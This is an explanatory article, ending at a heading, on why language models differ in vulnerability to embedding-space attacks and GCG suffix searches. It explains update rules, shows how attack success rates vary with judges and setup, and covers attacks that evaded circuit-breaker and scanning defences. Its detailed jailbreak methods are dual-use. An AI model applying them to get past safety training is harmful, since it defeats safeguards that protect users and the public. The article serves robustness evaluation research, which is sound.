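# Why language models differ in vulnerability to embedding-space adversarial attacks

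## What is an embedding-space attack, and how does it differ from searching over tokens?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to decline certain requests, and attackers look for inputs that bring out the declined answers anyway. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker directly alters the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input. In a token search, the attacker looks for words or word fragments that have the same effect. Both rely on the gradient, a calculation of how a small change in the input numbers would change the output. These attacks succeed within a few steps on some models and take much longer on others, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

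### From a prompt to a probability

A tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "The animal asleep in the garden is a" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token in its embedding table. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) depicts this lookup as a multiplication. Each token starts as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by the table gives the token's row.

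Everything after the lookup is differentiable arithmetic. The layers of the network transform the vectors, and the last layer gives a probability for each vocabulary token as the next one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this probability as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ are the $n$ tokens so far. The model writes a longer answer by choosing a token, appending it and running again, so the probability of a whole string of $H$ tokens is a product:

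$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A chat assistant works the same way. The software around it puts the user's text into a template, usually after instructions from the developer, and the model continues from where the answer should begin.

Refusal therefore also depends on probabilities. In the prevailing method, as Zou and colleagues describe it, developers fit a reward model to human annotators' preferences between answers, then use reinforcement learning to tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Other methods act on the probabilities directly. The training loss in *MIXAT* (2025) has one term that lowers the probability of harmful answers, one that raises the probability of safe answers, and a third on ordinary text that keeps the model useful. Both approaches make a model likely to answer a harmful request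 with an apology and unlikely to begin complying. A compliant opening still has some probability, though, and a different input can raise it. Wolf and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that any training which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts, and Zou and colleagues consider their results consistent with that.

### The loss that an attacker lowers

An attacker needs a number to push on. The usual choice is the negative log-probability of a target string $x^{\star}$, the opening words that the attacker wants the model to produce:

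$$L(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

With natural logarithms, a target with probability 0.10 has a loss of 2.30, and one with probability 0.90 has a loss of 0.11. Zou and colleagues' target was an affirmative opening that repeats the user's request. They left the rest of the answer unspecified because many different answers would serve, and because a complete answer fits only one request, while they wanted suffixes that work on many. They also decided against a one-token target such as "Sure", because an attack could make that word likely by steering the model to a different, innocent request. A low loss would then not show that the attack had worked.

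The attack works because a model tends to keep complying once its answer has begun with agreement. The loss is an imperfect proxy for the behaviour the attacker wants. In 2024 experiments by Schwinn and colleagues on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, lower losses went with more toxic answers. But *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) also reports cases where models produced the target and then repeated one phrase over and over.

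As a harmless example with invented numbers, suppose the target is the single word "cat" and the attacker can change only the token "garden" in the prompt above. Embeddings have two dimensions (real ones have thousands), and "garden" sits at (1.0, 0.5). The probability of "cat" is 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. The gradient of the loss at that position is $g = (0.8, -0.6)$, so the loss rises as the first coordinate grows and falls as the second grows.

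### Moving the vectors

The direct way to lower the loss is to step against the gradient and ignore the vocabulary. Schwinn and colleagues append a few free vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ to the vectors $e$ of the user's request, hold the model's weights fixed, and repeat

$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla L(e \,\|\, e_{\text{adv}}^{t})\right)$$

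where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\|$ means that one sequence follows the other. (The 2023 paper prints a plus sign in this formula, which would raise the loss; the minus is the one that descends.) Taking the sign makes every coordinate move by the same amount, however large or small the gradient is. When Schwinn and colleagues left the sign out in 2023, the attack still worked but needed about ten times as many iterations. The update moves all the free vectors at once and sets no limit on how far they go.

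In the example, a step of 0.5 moves the embedding of "garden" from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0). If the signs of the gradient stay the same, three more steps move it to (−1.0, 2.5). No token has this embedding, but the model accepts any vector of the right dimension and computes a next-token distribution from it as usual.

The embedding-space attack is very strong. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues used it to trigger the target response from Llama-2-7B-Chat on every prompt in Zou and colleagues' test set, with an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Their 2024 comparison covered five models, two of which had been through "circuit breaking", a training method meant to help models withstand attacks. The attack succeeded on every prompt for all five models and took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for GCG, the standard token search. However, it was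 allowed ten times as many iterations on the circuit-broken models as on the others, so the 100% success rates were not all measured under the same limit.

A bounded attack adds a leash. The attacker perturbs the prompt's own vectors by $\delta$, and each vector must stay within a radius $\varepsilon$ of where it started. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established for image classifiers. They wrote the update for raising the loss on a correct label. For lowering the loss on a target string the sign flips:

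$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(e + \delta^{t})\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is inside the radius and otherwise moves it to the nearest permitted point, which with ordinary Euclidean distance means shrinking it to length $\varepsilon$. With a radius of 0.5, the first step in the example, (−0.5, 0.5), is too long because its length is 0.71. The projection shrinks it to about (−0.35, 0.35), which puts the vector at (0.65, 0.85). Later steps can move the vector along the edge of the circle but not outside it.

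Limiting a perturbation to a small radius makes sense for images because a small enough change is invisible. People don't look at embedding vectors, so an attacker who only wants the answer has no reason to accept a limit. The radius matters to defenders who use adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs perturbed to make it fail. This training needs a new attack for every batch of data, and a token search takes too much computation for that. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) therefore replaced the search with perturbations inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each token embedding. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) still build on that scheme in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, and GCG is one of the four attacks they use to test the result.

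### Searching over real tokens

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a token search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It changes one token per step in a suffix after the user's request, so the model's input is always a sequence of real tokens.

1. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the vector at each position $i$ of the suffix.
2. The algorithm scores every vocabulary token at every position. If $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $E_{x_i}$ that of the token now in place, a straight-line prediction of the loss after the swap is $L + g_i \cdot (E_v - E_{x_i})$.
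3. At each position it keeps the $k$ tokens with the lowest predicted loss, and from these lists it draws a random batch of single swaps.
4. It runs the model on each prompt in the batch and computes the true loss.
5. It makes the swap with the lowest true loss and starts again.

Zou and colleagues write the score as a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. The entry of that gradient for token $v$ is $g_i \cdot E_v$, by the chain rule. The term for the current token, which this version omits, is the same for every candidate at a position, so both versions give the same ranking. The search is practical because multiplying the gradients by the embedding table scores the whole vocabulary at once, whereas testing every swap exactly would require running the model for each token at each position.

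The example has one position. Suppose the vocabulary contains four alternatives to "garden" and the candidate list holds two.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden (current) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| kennel | (−0.5, 1.5) | −1.80 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| basket | (0.0, 1.0) | −1.10 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| barn | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.76 | 1.54 | not checked |
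| sea | (1.5, −0.5) | +1.00 | 3.30 | not checked |

The move from "garden" to "basket" is (−1.0, 0.5), and its dot product with the gradient is 0.8 × (−1.0) + (−0.6) × 0.5 = −1.10. "Kennel" has a better score, but both words go on the list. In the exact check, "kennel" lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.05, presumably because kennels hold dogs, while "basket" raises it to 0.40, so the algorithm swaps in "basket" despite its worse score.

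The prediction for "kennel" failed because a gradient describes the loss only near the current vector, and swapping a token moves far from it. The more the loss curves, the sooner the linear estimate becomes inaccurate. The method also fails when the gradient at a position is zero, because every token there gets the same score and the candidate list is arbitrary. The analysis in *TAO-Attack* (2026), a later variant of this kind of attack, therefore does not guarantee any expected improvement at such a position. Another weakness is that step 5 of the published GCG algorithm never compares the winning candidate with the prompt it replaces, so a batch of bad candidates can increase the loss.

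Small design choices in such a search have large effects on its success rate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of exact checks and used them to try to make models output specified harmful strings word for word. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on only 3%, so a researcher who used AutoPrompt alone would have concluded that the model was nearly invulnerable.

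### Why a successful vector need not become a usable prompt

The obvious way to turn an embedding-space attack into text is to replace each optimised vector with the nearest token, but this can undo the attack. In the example, the unconstrained attack reached (−1.0, 2.5). Suppose that "cat" has probability 0.95 there. The nearest token is "kennel", at a distance of 1.12 (the projection error). Replacing the vector with "kennel" lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.05, because the low loss was at a point between the tokens.

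The same happens in real models. Schwinn and colleagues tried nearest-token replacement in 2024, but it produced no effective text attacks. Zou and colleagues had found attacks on free vectors "relatively trivial" to construct, but could not convert them into text. Zou's group also tested two methods that stay closer to the vocabulary during optimisation. PEZ takes its gradients at points already rounded to real tokens, and GBDA optimises a probability distribution over tokens. Neither produced a single exact target string on Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat.

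*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack, PEO, that changes the prompt's embedding vectors. Rounding the changed vectors to their nearest tokens gives back exactly the original prompt, so the text version of the attack is just the plain request, which the model already refuses.

The optimised vectors in an embedding-space attack can't be translated into text, but the attacked model can be made to write text jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training). Schwinn and colleagues used an embedding-space attack on Llama 2 and then asked it to write jailbreaks for requests it had not seen. With 200 tries per request, this succeeded for 43.6% of the requests, whereas without the attack the model generally declined to write any jailbreaks.

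### Who can mount each attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute any gradient. At the other two levels, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and sees either the output probabilities or just the generated text. An embedding-space attack needs white-box access, or at least an interface that accepts input vectors directly and some way to optimise them. Public chat services accept text instead of vectors, so the attack can't be run through them. Vectors optimised for one model are also useless on another, because each model has its own embedding space.

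The attack is therefore limited to models whose weights are public, which the attacker can run on their own hardware. The attacker could also fine-tune the refusals away, but Schwinn and colleagues argue that optimising attack vectors takes less computation. On requests that neither method had trained on, fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 iterations gave a success rate of 88.8%, and a single set of attack vectors, optimised over many requests at once, matched this after 9 iterations.

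GCG also needs gradients, but it produces text, which can be tried on other models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, and tested them on commercial systems of the time. They counted an attack as successful if any of their suffixes worked on a given request, and reached success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They warned against attributing the gap to robustness alone, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and others trained on its answers.

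A threat model covers both what the attacker can access and how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attack is one reworked for the particular model or defence under test. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues adapted an attack to a defence that scanned every substring of a prompt for harmful instructions. They replaced the incriminating words of the request with bland ones and relied on the optimised suffix and target to convey the rest, and the scanner found nothing. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. They call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. A model that withstands GCG, which is gradient-based, may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks.

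### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which an attack obtains the unwanted behaviour. It depends heavily on how success is judged. Zou and colleagues used two criteria: an exact match with a target string, or a reasonable attempt to carry out the harmful instruction. In a preprint of their 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal, and pointed out that this method counts harmful answers as safe if they contain an apology and nonsense as harmful if it doesn't.

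The measured success rate also depends on how many chances an attack gets. In the same preprint, individual attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 68.5% of the time when only the first answer with the target opening counted, and 100% of the time when success at any point in the optimisation counted. The published version uses the more lenient count, with 20 checks per attack. Compute is a third variable, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports how many floating-point operations an attack uses alongside the usual rates.

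Failed searches can also distort comparisons between models. With identical settings, GCG elicited harmful behaviour from Vicuna-7B on 99% of prompts and from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56%. But when Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests together, it worked on 84% of 100 unseen requests to Llama 2. The two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of GCG's failures on Llama-2-7B-Chat occurred because the search missed a suffix that would have worked.

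The measured difference in vulnerability between two models can depend on which judge scores the attacks. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* reports two success measures, ASR-M and ASR-J, for the same attacks on the same prompts. By ASR-M, Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO) succeeds on 59.62% of prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 38.65% for Qwen3-4B. By ASR-J, it succeeds on 71.73% for Llama and 72.69% for Qwen.

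## How large are the differences between models?

A fair comparison requires running the same attacks on every model with the same requests. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) did this for both embedding-space attacks and GCG on three open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025). The number before the "B" gives the billions of parameters. The requests came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own model for judging the answers. The paper is mainly about predicting gradients to save time, but it also ran every attack with exact gradients, and the table shows those results.

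### Two attacks on the same three models

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% (30–41) | 5.0% (3–8) |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 49.3% (44–55) | 17.2% (13–22) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 31.0% | 59.9% | 72.1% (67–77) | 49.4% (44–55) |

Each step column gives success rates for bounded embedding attacks run for that number of gradient steps. The brackets show 95% intervals, which reflect only uncertainty from the choice of requests.

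After ten steps, the embedding attack succeeded about twice as often on Qwen2.5-3B as on Qwen3-4B. For GCG, the ratio was about ten. The gaps in percentage points are closer, at 37 for the embedding attack and 44 for GCG. The GCG ratio is so large mainly because GCG rarely succeeded on Qwen3-4B, while the embedding attack succeeded there on more than a third of requests.

Both attacks rank the three models in the same order. This is weak evidence that some property of a model makes it weak or strong against both, because two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six. The order for the embedding attack also changes with the conditions. At two steps, it succeeded more often on Llama 2 than on Qwen2.5-3B. On JailbreakBench, another public set of harmful requests, the ten-step attack succeeded on 60% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B, 30% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Llama 2. This reverses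 the order of the last two models, but with 50 requests per model they differ by only two requests. The order for GCG stayed the same on JailbreakBench, with success rates of 60% for Qwen2.5-3B, 21% for Llama 2 and 0% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-3B is clearly the weakest of the three against GCG and against embedding attacks of five steps or more. It is less certain which of the other two better resists embedding attacks.

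The attacks may not have been equally strong on each model. Ciosek and colleagues tuned the radius and step size on separate requests, choosing the values that gave their predicted-gradient attack the most successes per second. They don't state the final values for each model, so the attack may have been allowed to change one model's vectors more than another's.

Ciosek and colleagues scored GCG on all 320 HarmBench requests, but for the embedding attacks they left out every request that the unattacked model already answered. They removed 40 requests for Llama 2, 26 for Qwen2.5-3B and, judging by the published percentages, 11 for Qwen3-4B. Counting the removed requests as successes would raise the ten-step rates to roughly 38% for Qwen3-4B, 56% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen2.5-3B, but would not change the order of the models.

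These omissions matter more for the GCG column. Llama 2 answered 12.5% of the requests without an attack, so its GCG rate of 17.2% is a small gain. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 8% without an attack but 49.4% under GCG. A general readiness to answer harmful requests can't explain its weakness, because it refused more of them than Llama 2 did before the attack. Random text doesn't explain it either. When Ciosek and colleagues appended random tokens without any search, Qwen2.5-3B answered 5.9% of the requests and Llama 2 answered 8.1%, so something about Qwen2.5-3B makes the search itself more effective.

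### A wider range with GCG alone

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three other models. They used AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and repeated each attack with ten random seeds. As judged by GPT-4o, GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the models also come from different developers and were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

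Tan and colleagues also scored the answers by searching for stock refusal phrases, which is a cruder method. This raised the rates to 93.3% for the Qwen model and 68.7% for the Llama model. The method was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and seldom uses such phrases in it.

The gap between two models can nearly disappear when the test requests change. On AdvBench, Tan and colleagues found a 23-point gap in attack success rate between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. When they switched to requests for harmful code, the rates were 66.1% for Qwen and 63.4% for Llama, as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below both, at 12.3%.

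### One model, many published rates

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model differ by more than most of these gaps. Zou and colleagues measured a 56% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Ciosek and colleagues measured 17.2%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports only 2% to 6% on JailbreakBench, depending on the source of the requests. GCG reached about 80% on Vicuna in the same evaluation, so the low rates on Llama-2 were not simply due to a broken attack.

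The rates vary so much that a reader who took Llama 2's rate from one paper and Qwen2.5-3B's from another could conclude that either model is the more vulnerable one. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, tested several configurations of each attack for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) and kept the most successful ones, but it still could not reproduce the published rates in some cases.

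### Where the spread comes from

The choice of judge alone can change the measured gap between models several-fold. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on three models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the responses with three judges. The first searches for refusal phrases, the second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and the third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that checks for refusal and rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

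| Judge | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna rate ÷ Llama rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 90% | 74% | 34% | 2.6 |
| Classifier | 36% | 24% | 4% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% | 28% | 18% | 1.9 |

All three judges rank Vicuna first and Llama 2 last, but the size of the gap between the two models varies widely by judge. The classifier's 4% is only two requests out of 50, so the ratio of nine is unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judges against human labels, so the table can't show which judge is right.

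If a judge makes more errors on some models than on others, the resulting gap in success rates looks the same as a real difference in vulnerability. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports such uneven errors. Two widely used judges scored more than five million answers, and how much they disagreed depended on the model, with biases of up to 24%. The disagreement varied even among four models descended from Mistral 7B. The paper also cites earlier work in which a judge wrongly flagged answers from circuit-broken models more often than answers from ordinary ones.

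A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same attack, because it may sample its verdicts at random. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked for ten verdicts on each attack instead of one and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but they didn't fall when the judge's randomness was switched off. The attacks in this experiment work without gradients, but researchers can use the same judges to score GCG.

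Details of the set-up matter about as much as the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six versions, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen:

- With the chat template that Meta recommends and a strict filter against unusable tokens, GCG succeeded on 77% of requests.
- With the template from a popular software library, it succeeded on 85%.
- With the model's weights rounded to 8-bit numbers, it succeeded on 71%.
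- Without a system message (the developer's instructions at the start of the template), it succeeded on 47%.

The other two versions changed the token filter and gave 73% and 78%. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the effect of the system message is as large as many reported differences between models. A researcher who includes a system message for one model but not another could produce such a difference by accident.

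On Llama-2-7B, Beyer and colleagues found that handling whitespace tokens wrongly in the target string reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. The model assigns high probability to whitespace in certain positions, so a target that lacks it is much harder to make likely, and the search is spent on overcoming the missing space. The error is hard to see in the output because whitespace often disappears when tokens are decoded into text. Tokenizers also treat spaces differently, so attack code that is correct for one model can be wrong for another.

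Studies also differ in how much computation they give the attack. With its default settings, GCG takes 500 steps and about 256,000 forward passes per request, by Beyer and colleagues' count. Nguyen and colleagues used 250 steps, Tan and colleagues used 200 with a small batch of candidates, and Ciosek and colleagues used only 25. A low success rate after 25 steps may mean that the model is resistant or that the search stopped too soon.

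Random seeds seem to matter less, at least for averages over many requests. Across Tan and colleagues' ten seeds, the success rates had standard deviations of 2 to 5 percentage points, far less than the gaps between their models on AdvBench. Changing the seed moved most of Monteuuis and colleagues' results by up to 20 points and one by 50, but they tested only ten requests, so each counted for ten points. Small test sets make success rates imprecise even with a perfect judge and a fixed seed. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%.

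The last source of spread is the number of answers that the researcher samples. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model with $p = 0.01$, for which the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try and about 60% with 90. A second model with $p = 0.05$ would look five times as vulnerable with one try, but with 90 tries its rate would be 99%, less than twice the first model's. With a thousand tries, both rates would be practically 100%.

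Real models behave somewhat like this. Llama 2 refused all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' requests when they sent each request once, without any attack. When they sent each 100 times, Qwen3-30B, used as the judge, flagged at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand found one for about 42%. The refusal-phrase rule gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent answers as successes. More tries also mean more chances for a judge to err. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the same formula gives a 60% chance of at least one false success in 90 independent checks. Such errors inflate the success rates of attacks that check the answer at every step rather than once at the end.

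### Better measures for comparing models

One remedy is to report attack success as a curve over computation instead of a single number. Beyer and colleagues recommend that comparisons fix either the budget or the success rate, and Nguyen and colleagues propose plotting success against the number of attempts. A model whose curve lies above another's throughout is more vulnerable to that attack at any budget. If the curves cross, which model is more vulnerable depends on the budget.

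Ciosek and colleagues' results give a rough curve of attack success rate against number of steps for each model, and the curves cross. Llama 2's rate rises from 39.3% at two steps to 49.3% at ten, while Qwen2.5-3B's rises from 31.0% to 72.1%. Llama 2 would therefore have seemed the more vulnerable model if the attacks had stopped after two steps. Perhaps the attacks that succeed on Llama 2 tend to do so quickly, and for many of the remaining requests no successful vectors may exist within the radius. Any explanation of the models' vulnerability should cover this difference, which a single success rate would hide.

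Floating-point operations, which *Risk Under Pressure* counts, are a better unit for the horizontal axis than steps, because the computation per step varies with the model and the attack. A step on a model with seven billion parameters needs more computation than one on a model with three billion, and a default GCG step needs about 500 forward passes, while an embedding step needs one forward and one backward pass. When a run fails, we know only that the computation needed to break the model on that request exceeds the budget. Dropping failed runs would make a resistant model look easy to break.

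A curve still depends on how the researcher configured the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared many variants of two text-based attacks and found that the best single variant missed requests on which other variants succeeded. It recommends reporting how typical the headline success rate is among the variants, and how many more requests succeed when all variants are counted together. In a comparison between models, these figures would show whether one model is weaker across all the settings tested or only under the ones chosen for the headline result.

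For embedding-space attacks there is another measure, the smallest radius that succeeds. For a request $x$ whose tokens have embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, it is

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x) = \min \{\varepsilon : \text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \text{ makes the model comply}\}$$

A researcher can estimate the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds on a given request by running the attack at several radii and narrowing the range. Repeating this across requests gives a distribution of smallest radii for each model. These distributions can separate models even when the success rate is 100% for all of them, as it was for Schwinn and colleagues' unconstrained attack. Ciosek and colleagues varied the radius during tuning, but they report success at the chosen radius, not the smallest successful radius for each request.

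The measure has two weaknesses. First, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on $\varepsilon^{*}$. Successful vectors may still exist at smaller radii where the attack fails, so a badly fitted attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Second, the scale of the embeddings differs between models. If vectors typically have length 1 in one model and length 10 in another, a radius of 0.5 is half the typical length in the first but only a twentieth in the second. Comparing the two models therefore requires dividing the radius by a typical length, such as the average length of a token's vector or its average distance to the nearest other token. These two choices can rank the models differently, because a model may have long vectors that lie close together.

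## How much apparent resistance comes from a badly fitted attack?

If an attack suits one model better than another, the second model looks more robust even if other inputs would break it. A faulty judge can create a similar false gap. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a gap of 24 percentage points between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B shrank to about one point under a better judge. A badly fitted attack could also create a false gap, and models would then differ less in vulnerability than attack success rates suggest.

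### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem years earlier and call it gradient masking, meaning that adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients are of little use for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all said to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masking, and attacks redesigned to get around it broke six of those completely and one partly.

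They found three causes of useless gradients, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients occur when a defence contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable, so the computed gradient is missing or wrong. The attacker runs the real step forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients occur when a defence alters the input or the network at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many runs.
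- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds a network's output back into it many times, which makes the computation extremely deep. The attacker rewrites the search in other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks with it.
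- An attack with no limit on distance succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. Some image models were therefore more robust than others, even against well-fitted attacks.

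### Warning signs in language models

An ordinary chat model has no deliberate gradient masking. Its layers are differentiable, and the same input gives the same probabilities apart from rounding. An attack on it can still be badly fitted, and the warning signs help detect this whatever the cause.

Ciosek and colleagues' results don't show the first sign, because their embedding attack succeeded more often with more steps on all three models. The second sign appears for Qwen3-4B, where their GCG runs succeeded only 5% of the time. In *Risk Under Pressure*, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests for this model, but two methods that don't use gradients did better. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 98%, and a set of stock jailbreak templates on 86%.

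The comparison is less direct than it would be for images, because GCG had only ten steps and adds a suffix to the request, whereas PAIR can change the whole prompt. Perhaps few short suffixes work on Qwen3-4B. Even so, the low GCG success rates are weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks in general.

### The circuit-breaker case

The third sign revealed the best-known case of a language model that only appeared robust. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that refusal training leaves a model able to produce harmful text, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still elicit it. Their defence acts on the model's internal representations, the vectors its layers compute as it processes and generates text.

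Training starts from the original model, which stays frozen, and a copy with adjustable weights. Both process the same text. If $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are their representations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\left(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\right) + c_r \left\|h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}}\right\|_2$$

The first term applies to harmful text and turns the copy's vectors away from the ones that led to harmful answers, because the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The second term applies to ordinary text and keeps the vectors where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers, because a request could have triggered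 a refusal instead of the representations they wanted to change.

In principle, this method needs no knowledge of the attack, since it disrupts the harmful answer itself. In the reported results, GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral-7B and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. The success rate of an unconstrained embedding-space attack fell from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3.

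Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these last figures suspicious because unconstrained attacks in other fields should always succeed. They conceded that this rule might not apply to language models. An attacker who can change every pixel can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but a language model might conceivably have no input that produces a harmful answer.

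They made three changes to the attack. They replaced the optimiser because it was very sensitive to its step size. They also replaced the filler used as the starting text with something more meaningful, because the models had produced the target string and then gone on repeating the filler. Finally, they sampled several answers during each attack.

| Embedding-space attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
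|---|---|---|
| Original attack, model without circuit breakers | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Original attack, model with circuit breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text, with circuit breakers | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same with several answers, with circuit breakers | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes raised the success rates by more than 40 points without any tuning, which suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from how the original attack was configured. The rest of the increase is harder to interpret, because sampling more answers can add both real and false successes. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random answers by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly flagged as harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 answers that the judge had passed as harmless, three were harmful. These checks make it unlikely that judge errors produced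 the 100% success rate, but the samples are small. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that judges validated on one model's answers become less reliable on other models and defences.

The improved attack also reached 100% success on three ordinary models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and a Mistral-7B without circuit breakers. When no radius limits how far the attack can move the vectors, the five models can therefore differ only in how much effort the attack takes, such as how many steps it needs or how far it must move the vectors. All five are fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, so the result does not prove that every language model would fail.

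Zou and colleagues call the embedding-space attack an "unrealistically strong threat model", while Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a sanity check and advise caution about any claim of high robustness against it. Text attacks may also underestimate a model's vulnerability, and their results depend heavily on the choice of target string.

### A target that suits some models better than others

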